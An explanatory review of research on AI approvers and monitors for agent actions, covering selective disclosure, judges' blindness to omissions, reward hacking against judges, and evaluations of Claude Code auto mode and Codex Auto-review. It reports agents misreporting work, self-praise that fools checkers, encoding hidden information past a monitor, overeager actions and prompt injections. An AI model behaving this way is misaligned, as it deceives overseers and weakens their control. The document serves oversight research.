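A sender often has several pieces of evidence and can choose which to show. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with the lower lifetime cost. Every figure on the chart may be right, but the buyer does not know which other comparisons the salesman could have shown. In Hyun Song Shin's formal version (2003), each piece of evidence is a result with two possible values, such as pass or fail, and the sender can disclose any subset of the results.

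Suppose an agent can run ten independent checks on a change, and a bad change passes each one with probability one half. The agent reports three passes and says nothing about the other seven checks. It can do this whenever at least three checks pass, and the probability of that for a bad change is

1 − (1 + 10 + 45)/1024 ≈ 94.5%

where 1, 10 and 45 are the numbers of ways in which zero, one or two of the ten checks can pass, and 1024 is the number of possible outcomes. If the approver had named three checks in advance, a bad change would pass all of them with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5%.

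To turn this into a likelihood ratio, suppose also that a good change passes each check with probability 0.9 and that 80% of changes are good. The table shows how strongly the same report of three passes supports the conclusion that a change is good, under different rules for choosing what to report.

| How the agent came to report three passes | Probability if the change is good | Probability if it is bad | Ratio | Chance that the change is good |
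|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approver named three checks in advance | 72.9% | 12.5% | 5.8 | 96% |
| The agent picked any three passes out of ten checks | almost 100% | 94.5% | 1.06 | 81% |
| The agent reported every pass out of ten checks | 0.0009% | 11.7% | 1 to 13,400 | 0.03% |

Suppose there are ten checks on a change, and an agent truthfully reports that three particular checks passed. If those three were named in advance, the report is good evidence for the change. If the agent picked which passes to report, the same report is almost no evidence. If the agent reports every pass, the other seven checks must have failed, and the report is overwhelming evidence against the change.

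A credulous approver assumes nobody selected the reported checks, so it would read the second or third report as if it were the first. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites a model in which a jury makes this mistake but still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information when both litigants produce evidence. An approver normally receives evidence from only one side, so nobody reports the seven failures.

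Real checks are rarely independent. If all ten test nearly the same thing, they will mostly pass or fail together, and the agent gains little by choosing among them. The agent also gains less when it has fewer checks to choose from. With five independent checks, a bad change would yield at least three passes half the time. The approver can remove the problem by choosing the checks itself, or by reading a complete log of the checks the agent ran.

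### Do models notice what is missing?

An approver with the full record could in principle compare it with the agent's account and notice what the account leaves out. Language models are much worse at noticing omissions than additions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with some elements removed, usually about a tenth, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from the software-sharing site GitHub.

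Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode had the best average F1 score for finding the missing elements, at 71.2%. On code changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored best, at 40.0%. When Fu and colleagues instead inserted foreign lines into the code changes at a similar rate, all three models tested this way scored at least 86.2%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss omissions because their attention mechanism works by relating pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to relate. Consistent with this, scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they marked each gap with a visible marker. Thinking mode raised scores by only 7.9%. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging because an agent hiding a risk may need to leave out only one fact.

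All 14 models are more than a year old. The task is also artificial, since an ordinary program can compare two versions of a file perfectly. An approver faces the harder problem of deciding whether a short summary leaves out something that matters.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in clinical notes. AI tools now write these notes from recorded consultations, and an LLM judge checks each note against the transcript for errors. The researchers, whose company runs one of the tested judges in production, built 500 pairs of notes that differ in a single fact. They removed a fact from one note in 298 of the pairs, and added or altered one in the other 202.

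Each judge was measured by how often it scored a flawed note below the correct version, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. Eight simple judge designs reached between 0.79 and 0.94 when facts were added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when facts were missing. Two of the designs showed the same difference with a Gemini model, so it was not specific to one model family.

A deployed judge receives one note, without the other version to compare it with, and has to decide whether to flag it. The table gives two flag rates for each of four methods, and the last column gives the difference between the two rates.

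| Method | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Complete notes flagged | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the transcript supports the note | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.7 |
| Also check whether anything important is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% | 8.5 |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% | 21.9 |
| List and check the facts within a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 30.7 |

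Telling the judge to look for missing information mainly made it stricter. It flagged four times as many notes with omissions, but it also flagged nearly a third of the complete ones. Asking the judge eight times and rewriting the prompt did not produce a usable detector either. The two methods that worked better had the judge look for each fact on a list instead of deciding whether anything was missing.

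Even the best method missed more than 60% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues also chose the flagging rules for the two better methods after seeing the results, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic. Some of the single-prompt method's advantage came from having more room to reason than the simple judges. None of the methods worked well when another part of the note still mentioned the removed fact.

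The simple judges ran without reasoning, on a budget meant to match everyday use, so a current model that reasons at length might do better. People may be less prone to this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

### Omission in approval requests

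No published study appears to test omission in approval requests directly. Such a test would pair the same record of a risky action with two accounts, identical except that one leaves out the sentence about the risk. It would also need harmless actions with equally short accounts, to show whether the approver draws a reasonable inference from the omission or refuses any request with a short account. *Gaming the Judge* comes close by changing the tone, since a confident rewrite can leave out a doubt, but the experiment did not isolate the omission.

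The medical results probably carry over best to cases where the record shows the risk but the agent's account omits it. In the branch example, the tool output lists remote branches, so an approver can work out that the deletion affects a shared server. But if it reads the account first and then checks each statement against the record, it may find nothing wrong, because a slanted account can be made up entirely of true statements. This check resembles the first method in the table, which barely distinguished incomplete notes from complete ones. An approver that first lists what matters about a deletion, such as where the branches are and whether they hold unmerged work, would have specific facts to look for.

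If the risk appears in neither the account nor the record, the approver can only reason from the silence, judging whether the agent would have mentioned a check for unmerged work if it had run one. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) poses a related problem, in which a model must decide whether something's absence from the evidence justifies a negative answer or leaves the question open. For example, a branch's absence from a list of unmerged branches shows that it is merged only if the list is complete. If the agent has a motive to stay silent, the approver must also consider which facts the agent would prefer to leave out.

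## Does rewarding approval teach agents to write for the approver?

Experimenters wrote most of the slanted accounts described so far, or had another model write them. Training can produce similar text without anyone asking for it. If an agent's reward depends on a verdict, and the verdict depends partly on what the agent writes, training makes wording that raises approval more common, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

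### A reward with two terms

Suppose an agent submits an action *a* with a text *t* and earns a reward equal to its chance of approval:

R(a, t) = Q(a) + W(a, t)

Q(a) is the chance that the approver allows the bare action, and W(a, t) is how much the text changes that chance. In the invented example from the first section, Q is 0.8 for a good action and 0.2 for a bad one. When the account is favourable, W is 0.1 for a good action and 0.3 for a bad one.

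In one common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times and the approver judges each attempt. The algorithm compares each verdict with the group's average, then makes everything in the above-average attempts more likely, including the rationale's wording. It does not separate credit for the action from credit for the text. If attempts with a reassuring sentence pass more often, the next batch will contain more such sentences.

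The table shows what the agent gains by attaching a favourable account to every command, depending on how often it chooses a good action. The last column shows how often it would have to choose a good action to get the same approval rate without those accounts.

| Share of good actions | Approved, bare commands | Approved, with accounts | Share of good actions needed to match this with bare commands |
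|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 74% | 86% | impossible |

Learning one writing habit gains the weakest agent as much approval as tripling its share of good actions would. The agent can also reuse the habit across tasks, but it has to work out a good action for each one. The strongest agent gains less from writing for the approver but still has a reason to do it, because the approver refuses a fifth of good commands that come without an explanation.

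The agent also gains less from improving its actions when every command comes with a favourable account. Replacing a bad action with a good one raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points with bare commands, but only 40 with accounts. These increases measure how well the approver discriminates between good and bad actions, so text that reduces discrimination also weakens the training signal for good work.

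### Which shortcuts training finds

Training can reinforce a kind of text only if the model sometimes writes it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model produces a certain kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. They then trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. In most runs, they had first fine-tuned the model to occasionally give fourteen kinds of answers that contained no solution.

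One of these shortcuts took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure, but in 6 of those runs the judge accepted a different shortcut more often. What an agent learns therefore depends on its existing writing habits as well as the approver's error rates. In three control runs without the preparatory fine-tuning, no shortcut took hold within 300 training steps.

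All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The training method partly explains this. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts one attempt out of eight, that attempt gets a value of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted attempt gets only about 0.5. A rare approval therefore changes the model much more than a common one, and on a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts.

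### What models have learned to write

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early case of self-praise. The researchers trained a chat assistant, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using a reward model that scored its answers against written principles. In preliminary experiments, the assistant often praised its own answers, which interfered with the scoring. The researchers noticed this by inspecting the answers and wrote an additional principle against it. They gave the principle to the same reward model without retraining it, and they report that this kind of correction was markedly effective.

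He, Li and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *AdvancedIF* when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A second model checked each response against a list of criteria, and the response earned a reward of 1 if it met them all and 0 otherwise. Early in the project, the model began to state that it had followed every instruction, and the checker sometimes gave it undeserved rewards. Because there was no partial credit, a response that missed one criterion could go from no reward to the full reward if such a statement misled the checker.

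He and colleagues trained the checker on human experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every task, one of which required the response to be free of oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation. They say that this fully solved the problem in their experiments and that the behaviour tended to return without the added criteria, but they give examples rather than counts as evidence.

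*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports self-praise in what should have been neutral tool output. Qwen-AgentWorld is a model that simulates an agent's environment by predicting, for example, what a terminal would display after a command. A judge scored these predictions during training, and the simulator learned to add assurances that operations had succeeded and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose without any gain in accuracy, though the paper does not report by how much.

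This case matters for approvers because they normally have good reason to trust tool output more than the agent's own prose. The Qwen team responded by basing part of the reward on programs that check correctness, which wording can't influence. They also had the judge grade predictable content by exact match and showed it the predicted output without the simulator's reasoning.

Similar text can emerge even if nobody trains a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly revised another model's prompt to improve that model's scores. One judge graded rationales and weighted certain terms heavily, so the program changed the prompt to make every rationale begin with a standard passage full of those terms. This raised the scores but added nothing of substance. In the same project, a judge's agreement with human labels fell from 80% on the small sample used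 for tuning to 51.9% on the full set, so a small test can make a judge look far more reliable than it is.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides evidence that is harder to interpret. When training penalised whatever a judge flagged, explanations after the code became more common among cheating solutions (29%, up from 5%), but they correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes. Simulated monitors that made mistakes at random prevented cheating at least as well as real judges of equal or higher accuracy. Training can exploit a judge's consistent trust in a certain kind of explanation, but it can't exploit random mistakes because they have no pattern.

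### More convincing errors without self-praise

Training against a judge does not always produce flattering text. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model answer school mathematics problems and judge the answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. A restricted answer format suppressed the model's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. Approval rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge also became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with its discrimination falling from 31 points to 6.

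Zhou found no sign that the model had learned surface tricks. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average and neatly structured but had faulty arithmetic, and a rule against self-praise would not have caught them. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers more often after the training, so it had not merely exploited the quirks of one judge. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct ones, training did not inflate the judge's approval, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

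The possible damage depends on how often the model is right. If *g* is the share of correct answers, then

approval rate − g = (1 − g) × false approval rate − g × false refusal rate

The right-hand side cannot exceed 1 − g, because a judge can falsely approve only wrong answers. At 20% accuracy, approval can exceed accuracy by up to 80 points, and Zhou observed a gap of about 74. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered truthfully 89% of the time, the limit was 11 points, but approval stayed about 4 points below accuracy.

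Generic persuasion also has limits. Yang and colleagues cite a test by Zheng and colleagues in which constant persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, although more structured attacks did better. Similarly, fixed assurances almost never changed a refusal in the code-review experiments. Training that rewards task-specific text could be a bigger problem, because it can produce arguments that fit the case.

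An approver that plays no part in training can still create this pressure if the agent may try again, because retrying selects for explanations that win approval. Zhou got the same pattern without training by generating several answers and keeping those the judge preferred. Suppose a refused agent resubmits the same command with a new explanation each time, and each version has an independent 10% chance of approval. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

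### What MONA does and does not prevent

MONA, the training method from the first section that looks only one step ahead, removes part of this incentive. In the branch example, an ordinary agent might learn to say early on that tidying the shared server is part of the task, because this makes a later delete command easier to approve. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for that later benefit, but its reward still includes the term W for the current step.

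In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, while a monitor watched for references to the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the agent to encode the nationality in the rewritten text for use in its decision, but training with MONA did not. For single-step reward hacking, Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that help the overseer recognise bad actions.

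They also assumed in most experiments that the overseer's approval was good, which is difficult to guarantee in practice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. In a game on a four-by-four grid, the agent is supposed to put a block in a box, but it can also obstruct a camera and score twice. Heath trained two classifiers, one to estimate the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and used the difference between the two estimates as the approval.

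| Training method | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original MONA work, so they do not independently confirm it. In about 88% of cases in the last row, the agent neither cheated nor completed the task as intended. Heath attributes this mainly to insufficient training. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can barely act has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence about learned approval. The agent also wrote no text, so the experiment could not test whether it would learn to persuade its overseer.

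### Rewarding accurate reports separately

Developers could instead reward an agent for describing its work accurately, whether or not the work succeeded. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty λ whenever a checker finds a false claim. If the checker catches a share *d* of false claims, a false account still pays when

W(a, t) > λ × d

In the worked example, an agent with a bad action gains 0.3 from a favourable account. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it missed about 40% of them, so *d* would be about 0.6. The penalty would then have to exceed 0.5, or half the reward for a guaranteed approval, for the agent to do better by leaving out the false claim.

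Better checkers would allow smaller penalties. In Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector, the same model receives guidance based on common kinds of false report. With this guidance, it scored 93% at separating faithful from unfaithful claims, about 13 points higher than with the plain request. The researchers suggest that such checks could inform training feedback, but they tested the detector only on finished reports. An agent trained against the detector would tend to learn to make the kinds of false claim it misses, so *d* could fall during training.

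A checker can compare a claim about completed work with the record, but an agent's explanation of why it chose an action is harder to verify. The action and the explanation can look the same whether the stated reason led to the choice or the model supplied it afterwards. A reward model given only the action and the explanation therefore cannot favor faithful explanations over invented ones, and can only reward explanations for how good they sound.

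In work published in late 2025, OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a confession, which states whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a shortcut. OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5 often confessed to faults it had concealed in its answer, and that training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions. The method does not change how the answer itself is rewarded, so persuasive text there can still earn a reward.

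Rewards for honesty can also encourage a style that merely sounds honest. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies training in which a lie detector assists the oversight. Its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every response by expressing regret and then announcing a disclosure. Many of the responses were truthful, but the pattern suggests that the opening earned high rewards regardless of what followed. The Llama models in the study showed only mild habits of this kind. An approver learns nothing from such an opening, or from a caveat, when it is attached to every submission.

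The rewards are also harder to separate if the approver reads the confession. If the approver refuses an action because of an admission, and developers later train the agent on its approval rate, training will again favour leaving out such admissions.

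## What is gained and lost by hiding the agent's words from the approver?

An agent cannot sway an approver with text that the approver never receives. But hiding the text also removes any true information in it, including admissions of problems, which are often the most credible part of an agent's report. Whether hiding it is worthwhile depends on what the approver can still learn from the rest of the submission. The best-documented case in regular use is the reasoning-blind approver in Claude Code's auto mode.

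### What auto mode removes

In the design of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic published in March 2026, the approver does not review edits inside the project directory or operations that only read files. It reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions unless a narrow rule already allows them.

Claude Code first removes the agent's own messages, the short descriptions attached to its calls and everything the tools returned. The agent's messages could contain a persuasive argument, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. The tool results could contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

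Hiding the agent's messages also removes the incentive to write them to persuade the approver, because neither training nor repeated attempts can reward text that the approver does not see.

### Two stages and their errors

The approver works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, reads the submission and answers with a single yes or no. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the approver reads the same input again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

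Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration. In the overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to outsiders.

| Approver | Harmless calls refused | Overeager actions allowed | Exfiltration attempts allowed |
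|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only reverse the filter's refusals, so it cannot catch anything the filter has let through. It released about 810 of the 850 harmless calls that the filter had blocked, but also about five of the 52 overeager actions. The filter alone separated harmless calls from overeager actions by about 85 points, and the two stages together by about 83. The second stage therefore mainly made the approver less strict. This is still a large practical gain, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones, and a filter that blocked one in twelve harmless actions would constantly interrupt the agent.

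The 17% figure is about nine of 52 actions, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that were discovered afterwards, so it may leave out the kinds that people tend to miss.

### What happened when the approver saw more or less

In Anthropic's tests of other inputs, the approver did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. When the approver saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

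These are the only published results that compare versions of a deployed approver with and without the agent's prose, and they are weak evidence. Anthropic gives the direction of each change but no figures. It also added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so the tool results alone could have caused the drop. The test set is so small that a few changed verdicts could look like a real difference.

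The results for tool calls alone are easier to interpret, because a command seldom shows whether the user wanted it. In the branch example, an approver that saw only the delete command would refuse it whether the user had asked for a general clean-up or had named every remote branch on the list.

### The approver can find its own excuse

In most of the false approvals that Anthropic examined, the approver correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. In other cases, the approver took the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

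Hiding the agent's prose cannot prevent this error. Anthropic wanted to keep the agent from arguing that the user had implicitly approved an action, but the approver can reach the same conclusion from the user's messages alone. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the approver's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

This design relies heavily on user messages. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access various defences leave open to agents, tested auto mode by getting the agent to propose particular tool calls. When the instruction to make a call was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. That may be correct, since a user who asks for a specific action has usually authorised it. But the approver then depends on the user having actually written the text that appears in the user message.

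Delegation breaks this assumption, so Claude Code runs the approver when one agent hands a task to another, while the approver can still tell that the order came from an agent. When the second agent returns its results, the approver runs again and checks that agent's full list of actions. If it finds a problem, Claude Code passes the results on with a warning.

### Changes since March 2026

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the approver still does not read the agent's messages or command output, but it now receives more information from other sources, including CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the main agent also reads. Anyone who can edit this file can put text in front of the approver. To prevent a similar problem, Claude Code does not accept settings for the approver from a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply rules that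 allow its own commands.

The rules on consent are also more explicit. The approver blocks some actions, including data exfiltration, even if the user asks for them. It blocks other risky actions unless an exception applies or the user has specifically described the action. For example, a request to force-push a particular branch authorises that force-push, but a request to clean up a repository does not. The defaults have become looser in one respect, since in March they blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch and they now allow them in the repository where the agent is working.

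In August, Anthropic described further changes it had made after tests by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety. Apollo had inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the approver more context, such as the current state of the git repository, whether a repository is public, and rules for handling sensitive data. The approver then missed 7% of all Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

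Claude Code collects the repository's state itself, so the approver can recover some of the information lost by hiding tool results without relying on the agent's description. It is uncertain how much this helped, because the rules changed at the same time and Anthropic did not report whether false refusals rose.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

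### Comparison with human approvers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers who worked with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode refused 937 (89%).

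When the testers and auto mode disagreed, the testers rarely did better. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The testers also became less careful during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers protecting their own work. People in a smaller study described earlier, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, refused 45% of unsafe requests shown in a conventional prompt. Anthropic's experiment also had only one planted command per session, and Anthropic reported no false refusal rates, so we can't tell how well either approver distinguished good commands from bad ones. The experiment supports auto mode as an alternative to habitual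 clicking, the comparison Anthropic cares about, but it isn't evidence for hiding the agent's prose, because no version of the approver could read that prose.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work could explain part of this gap.

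### When the command does not show who authorised it

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. For each request, the researchers fixed which targets the user had authorised and placed them beside similar targets that the agent had to leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the agent, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

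The discrimination figures in this table come from the published counts.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions refused | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% (115 of 142) | 19.8% (22 of 111) | −1 point |
| The 160 that the approver reviewed | 70.3% (64 of 91) | 31.9% (22 of 69) | −2 points |
| The 32 in branch clean-up | 77.3% (17 of 22) | 20.0% (2 of 10) | 3 points |

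On the branch clean-up tasks, auto mode did no better than chance at separating safe from unsafe actions. These tasks closely resemble an example Anthropic gives of what its approver should block. The approver reviewed every action, all of them git commands, and allowed 17 of the 22 unsafe ones.

The other 93 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode did not review. The agent often made these edits when it could not find the usual command, and 51 of them were unsafe. These unsafe edits raised the overall miss rate above the approver's own, but hiding the agent's prose did not cause those misses.

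Some of the approver's own errors probably occur because it cannot see where the agent got a name or value. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel their stale job for a certain ticket, which authorises the agent to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. An approver that cannot see the job list has little basis for telling which of these is the user's. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a job, the approver cannot tell whether the agent found it through a query or made it up.

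The approver was somewhat better at catching commands with a wide scope than commands that affected a single wrong target, although the mix of tasks partly explains this. A precise command looks routine to anyone who doesn't know who owns the target, whereas a broad one looks risky in itself. When the targets were in a high-impact environment, the approver became stricter but no better at recognising what the user had authorised. False refusals rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while false approvals fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

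These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately built difficult cases. They used simulated tools, ran each request once and tested the April 2026 version. Repeated attempts at blocked commands inflated the number of false refusals. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Nobody has repeated the test with the job lists and branch lists visible to the approver, so the number of errors those lists would prevent is unknown.

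### What the Codex reviewer sees

OpenAI released Auto-review, its own approver for Codex, in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond these limits, and actions within them run without review.

Unlike Claude Code's approver, the reviewer reads tool outputs and the agent's progress updates, but not the agent's private reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. It can also run its own read-only checks, but rarely does. The documentation does not specify whether a request includes a justification from the agent.

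Codex therefore makes nearly the opposite trade-off to Claude Code. If the agent picked a job from a list, the Codex reviewer may be able to read the list and check the choice. But the reviewer can also read whatever the agent told the user about that choice, and any instructions an attacker planted in the tool output.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That last rate fell to 90.2% when the test included other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions. The researchers say that the reviewer let most of these additional cases through because they were not serious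 enough.

Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers could in some cases mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not authorised. They also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could submit a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Why the companies' figures cannot settle the question

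Anthropic's 17% false approvals and the 9.7% implied by OpenAI's 90.3% don't show that the approver should read more, because the companies tested different kinds of cases. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 actions in real sessions, while OpenAI's cases are synthetic. On Anthropic's own synthetic exfiltration attempts, its approver missed only 5.7%. Each company also chose its own cases and decided what counted as dangerous.

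False refusal rates are also hard to compare. The Codex reviewer turned down 0.9% of the requests it received but only 0.07% of all actions, because most actions stay inside the sandbox. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from a system that reviews many ordinary commands inside the project. OpenAI (2026) describes the sandbox and the reviewer as parts of one arrangement, and a tighter or looser sandbox would change which requests the reviewer receives.

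The approvers also ran on different models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with different instructions. Even with identical test cases, different results could come from any of these factors rather than from the visible prose.

One test compared the two products directly. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each on several agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference existed even without an approver. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the unprotected Claude models and 19.03% of the time against unprotected GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against its agent, while auto mode had very few such attacks to prevent.

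### Redaction helps in code review but hurts in web tasks

Two controlled experiments hid an agent's or author's text from an otherwise unchanged reviewer, with apparently opposite results. In the code-review study described earlier, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that tailored descriptions got 32 of 33 vulnerable changes past Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They then removed parts of the text and resubmitted the changes.

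Removing the main description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. Removing the commit message and code comments as well restored it in 12 of the other 16. The remaining four had also passed review with a neutral description, so persuasion does not explain them. Redaction undid the whole effect of the slanted text, but it did not make the reviewers better than they had been with neutral descriptions.

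In *Gaming the Judge*, by contrast, hiding the agent's original reasoning made judges of web tasks recognise fewer real successes. The largest drop was 13 percentage points, for o4-mini. F1 scores also fell for many judges. The researchers suggest the judges could not interpret the actions properly without the reasoning.

Both results can hold because the record that remains reveals more in code review than in web tasks. A code reviewer without the description still has the complete change, which contains the vulnerability, and can search the rest of the project. In a web task, an action may consist of typing into a box identified only by the number 1604. The screenshots help, but the agent's reasoning explains which box that was, why the agent used it and how the step fits the task.

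The code reviewer and the web judge also answer different questions. The code reviewer decides whether a change is dangerous, and one visible flaw is enough to refuse it. The web judge decides whether the agent met every requirement of a task, which means connecting many small steps. An approver's task is usually closer to the code reviewer's, but deciding what the user authorised can also require connecting many steps.

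The experiments also measured different errors. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested redaction only on vulnerable changes, so they could not detect an increase in false refusals. A sound change that looks odd without its explanation might fail the redacted review. The main finding in *Gaming the Judge* about hiding reasoning concerns real successes, which a stricter judge would reject more often. A reviewer that became stricter without the text could produce both findings.

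False refusals may do less harm in a deployed approver than in an evaluation. When Claude Code or Codex blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its refusals. In an evaluation, the agent has no such opportunity when a judge fails a successful run. But the agent also learns from each refusal what the approver objects to, so both products limit repeated attempts by stopping the agent or bringing in a person after three refusals in a row.

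### Text that survives inside the action

Some of the agent's words are part of the action, so the approver can't see exactly what will run if they are hidden. These words include commit messages, code comments, and the names of files, branches and functions. The agent often chooses these names, and a reassuring name can misdescribe the contents.

In the code-review tests, removing the description restored detection in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code but in only 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that CodeRabbit was influenced mainly by commit messages and comments. In one case, CodeRabbit accepted a change after its automatic search for a protective function matched a comment instead of working code.

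A program can remove comments before the approver reads a script, at the risk of hiding useful warnings. Names are harder to remove because the code needs them to run. Anthropic instead tells its approver to judge a command by its real effect rather than its surface text, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the approver is supposed to evaluate the script. This works only if the approver can see the script's contents in the agent's tool calls. A script that was already in the project would reach the agent as a tool result, which Claude Code withholds from the approver.

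### Replacing the agent's words with observed effects

An approver can run a command in isolation to see what it does, instead of asking the agent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPER that does this. It takes a snapshot of the agent's environment, runs the command with the network switched off and gives the approver a short report of what changed. CAPER keeps the changes if the approver allows the command. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was refused.

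They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver cannot tell the two apart from the request and command alone.

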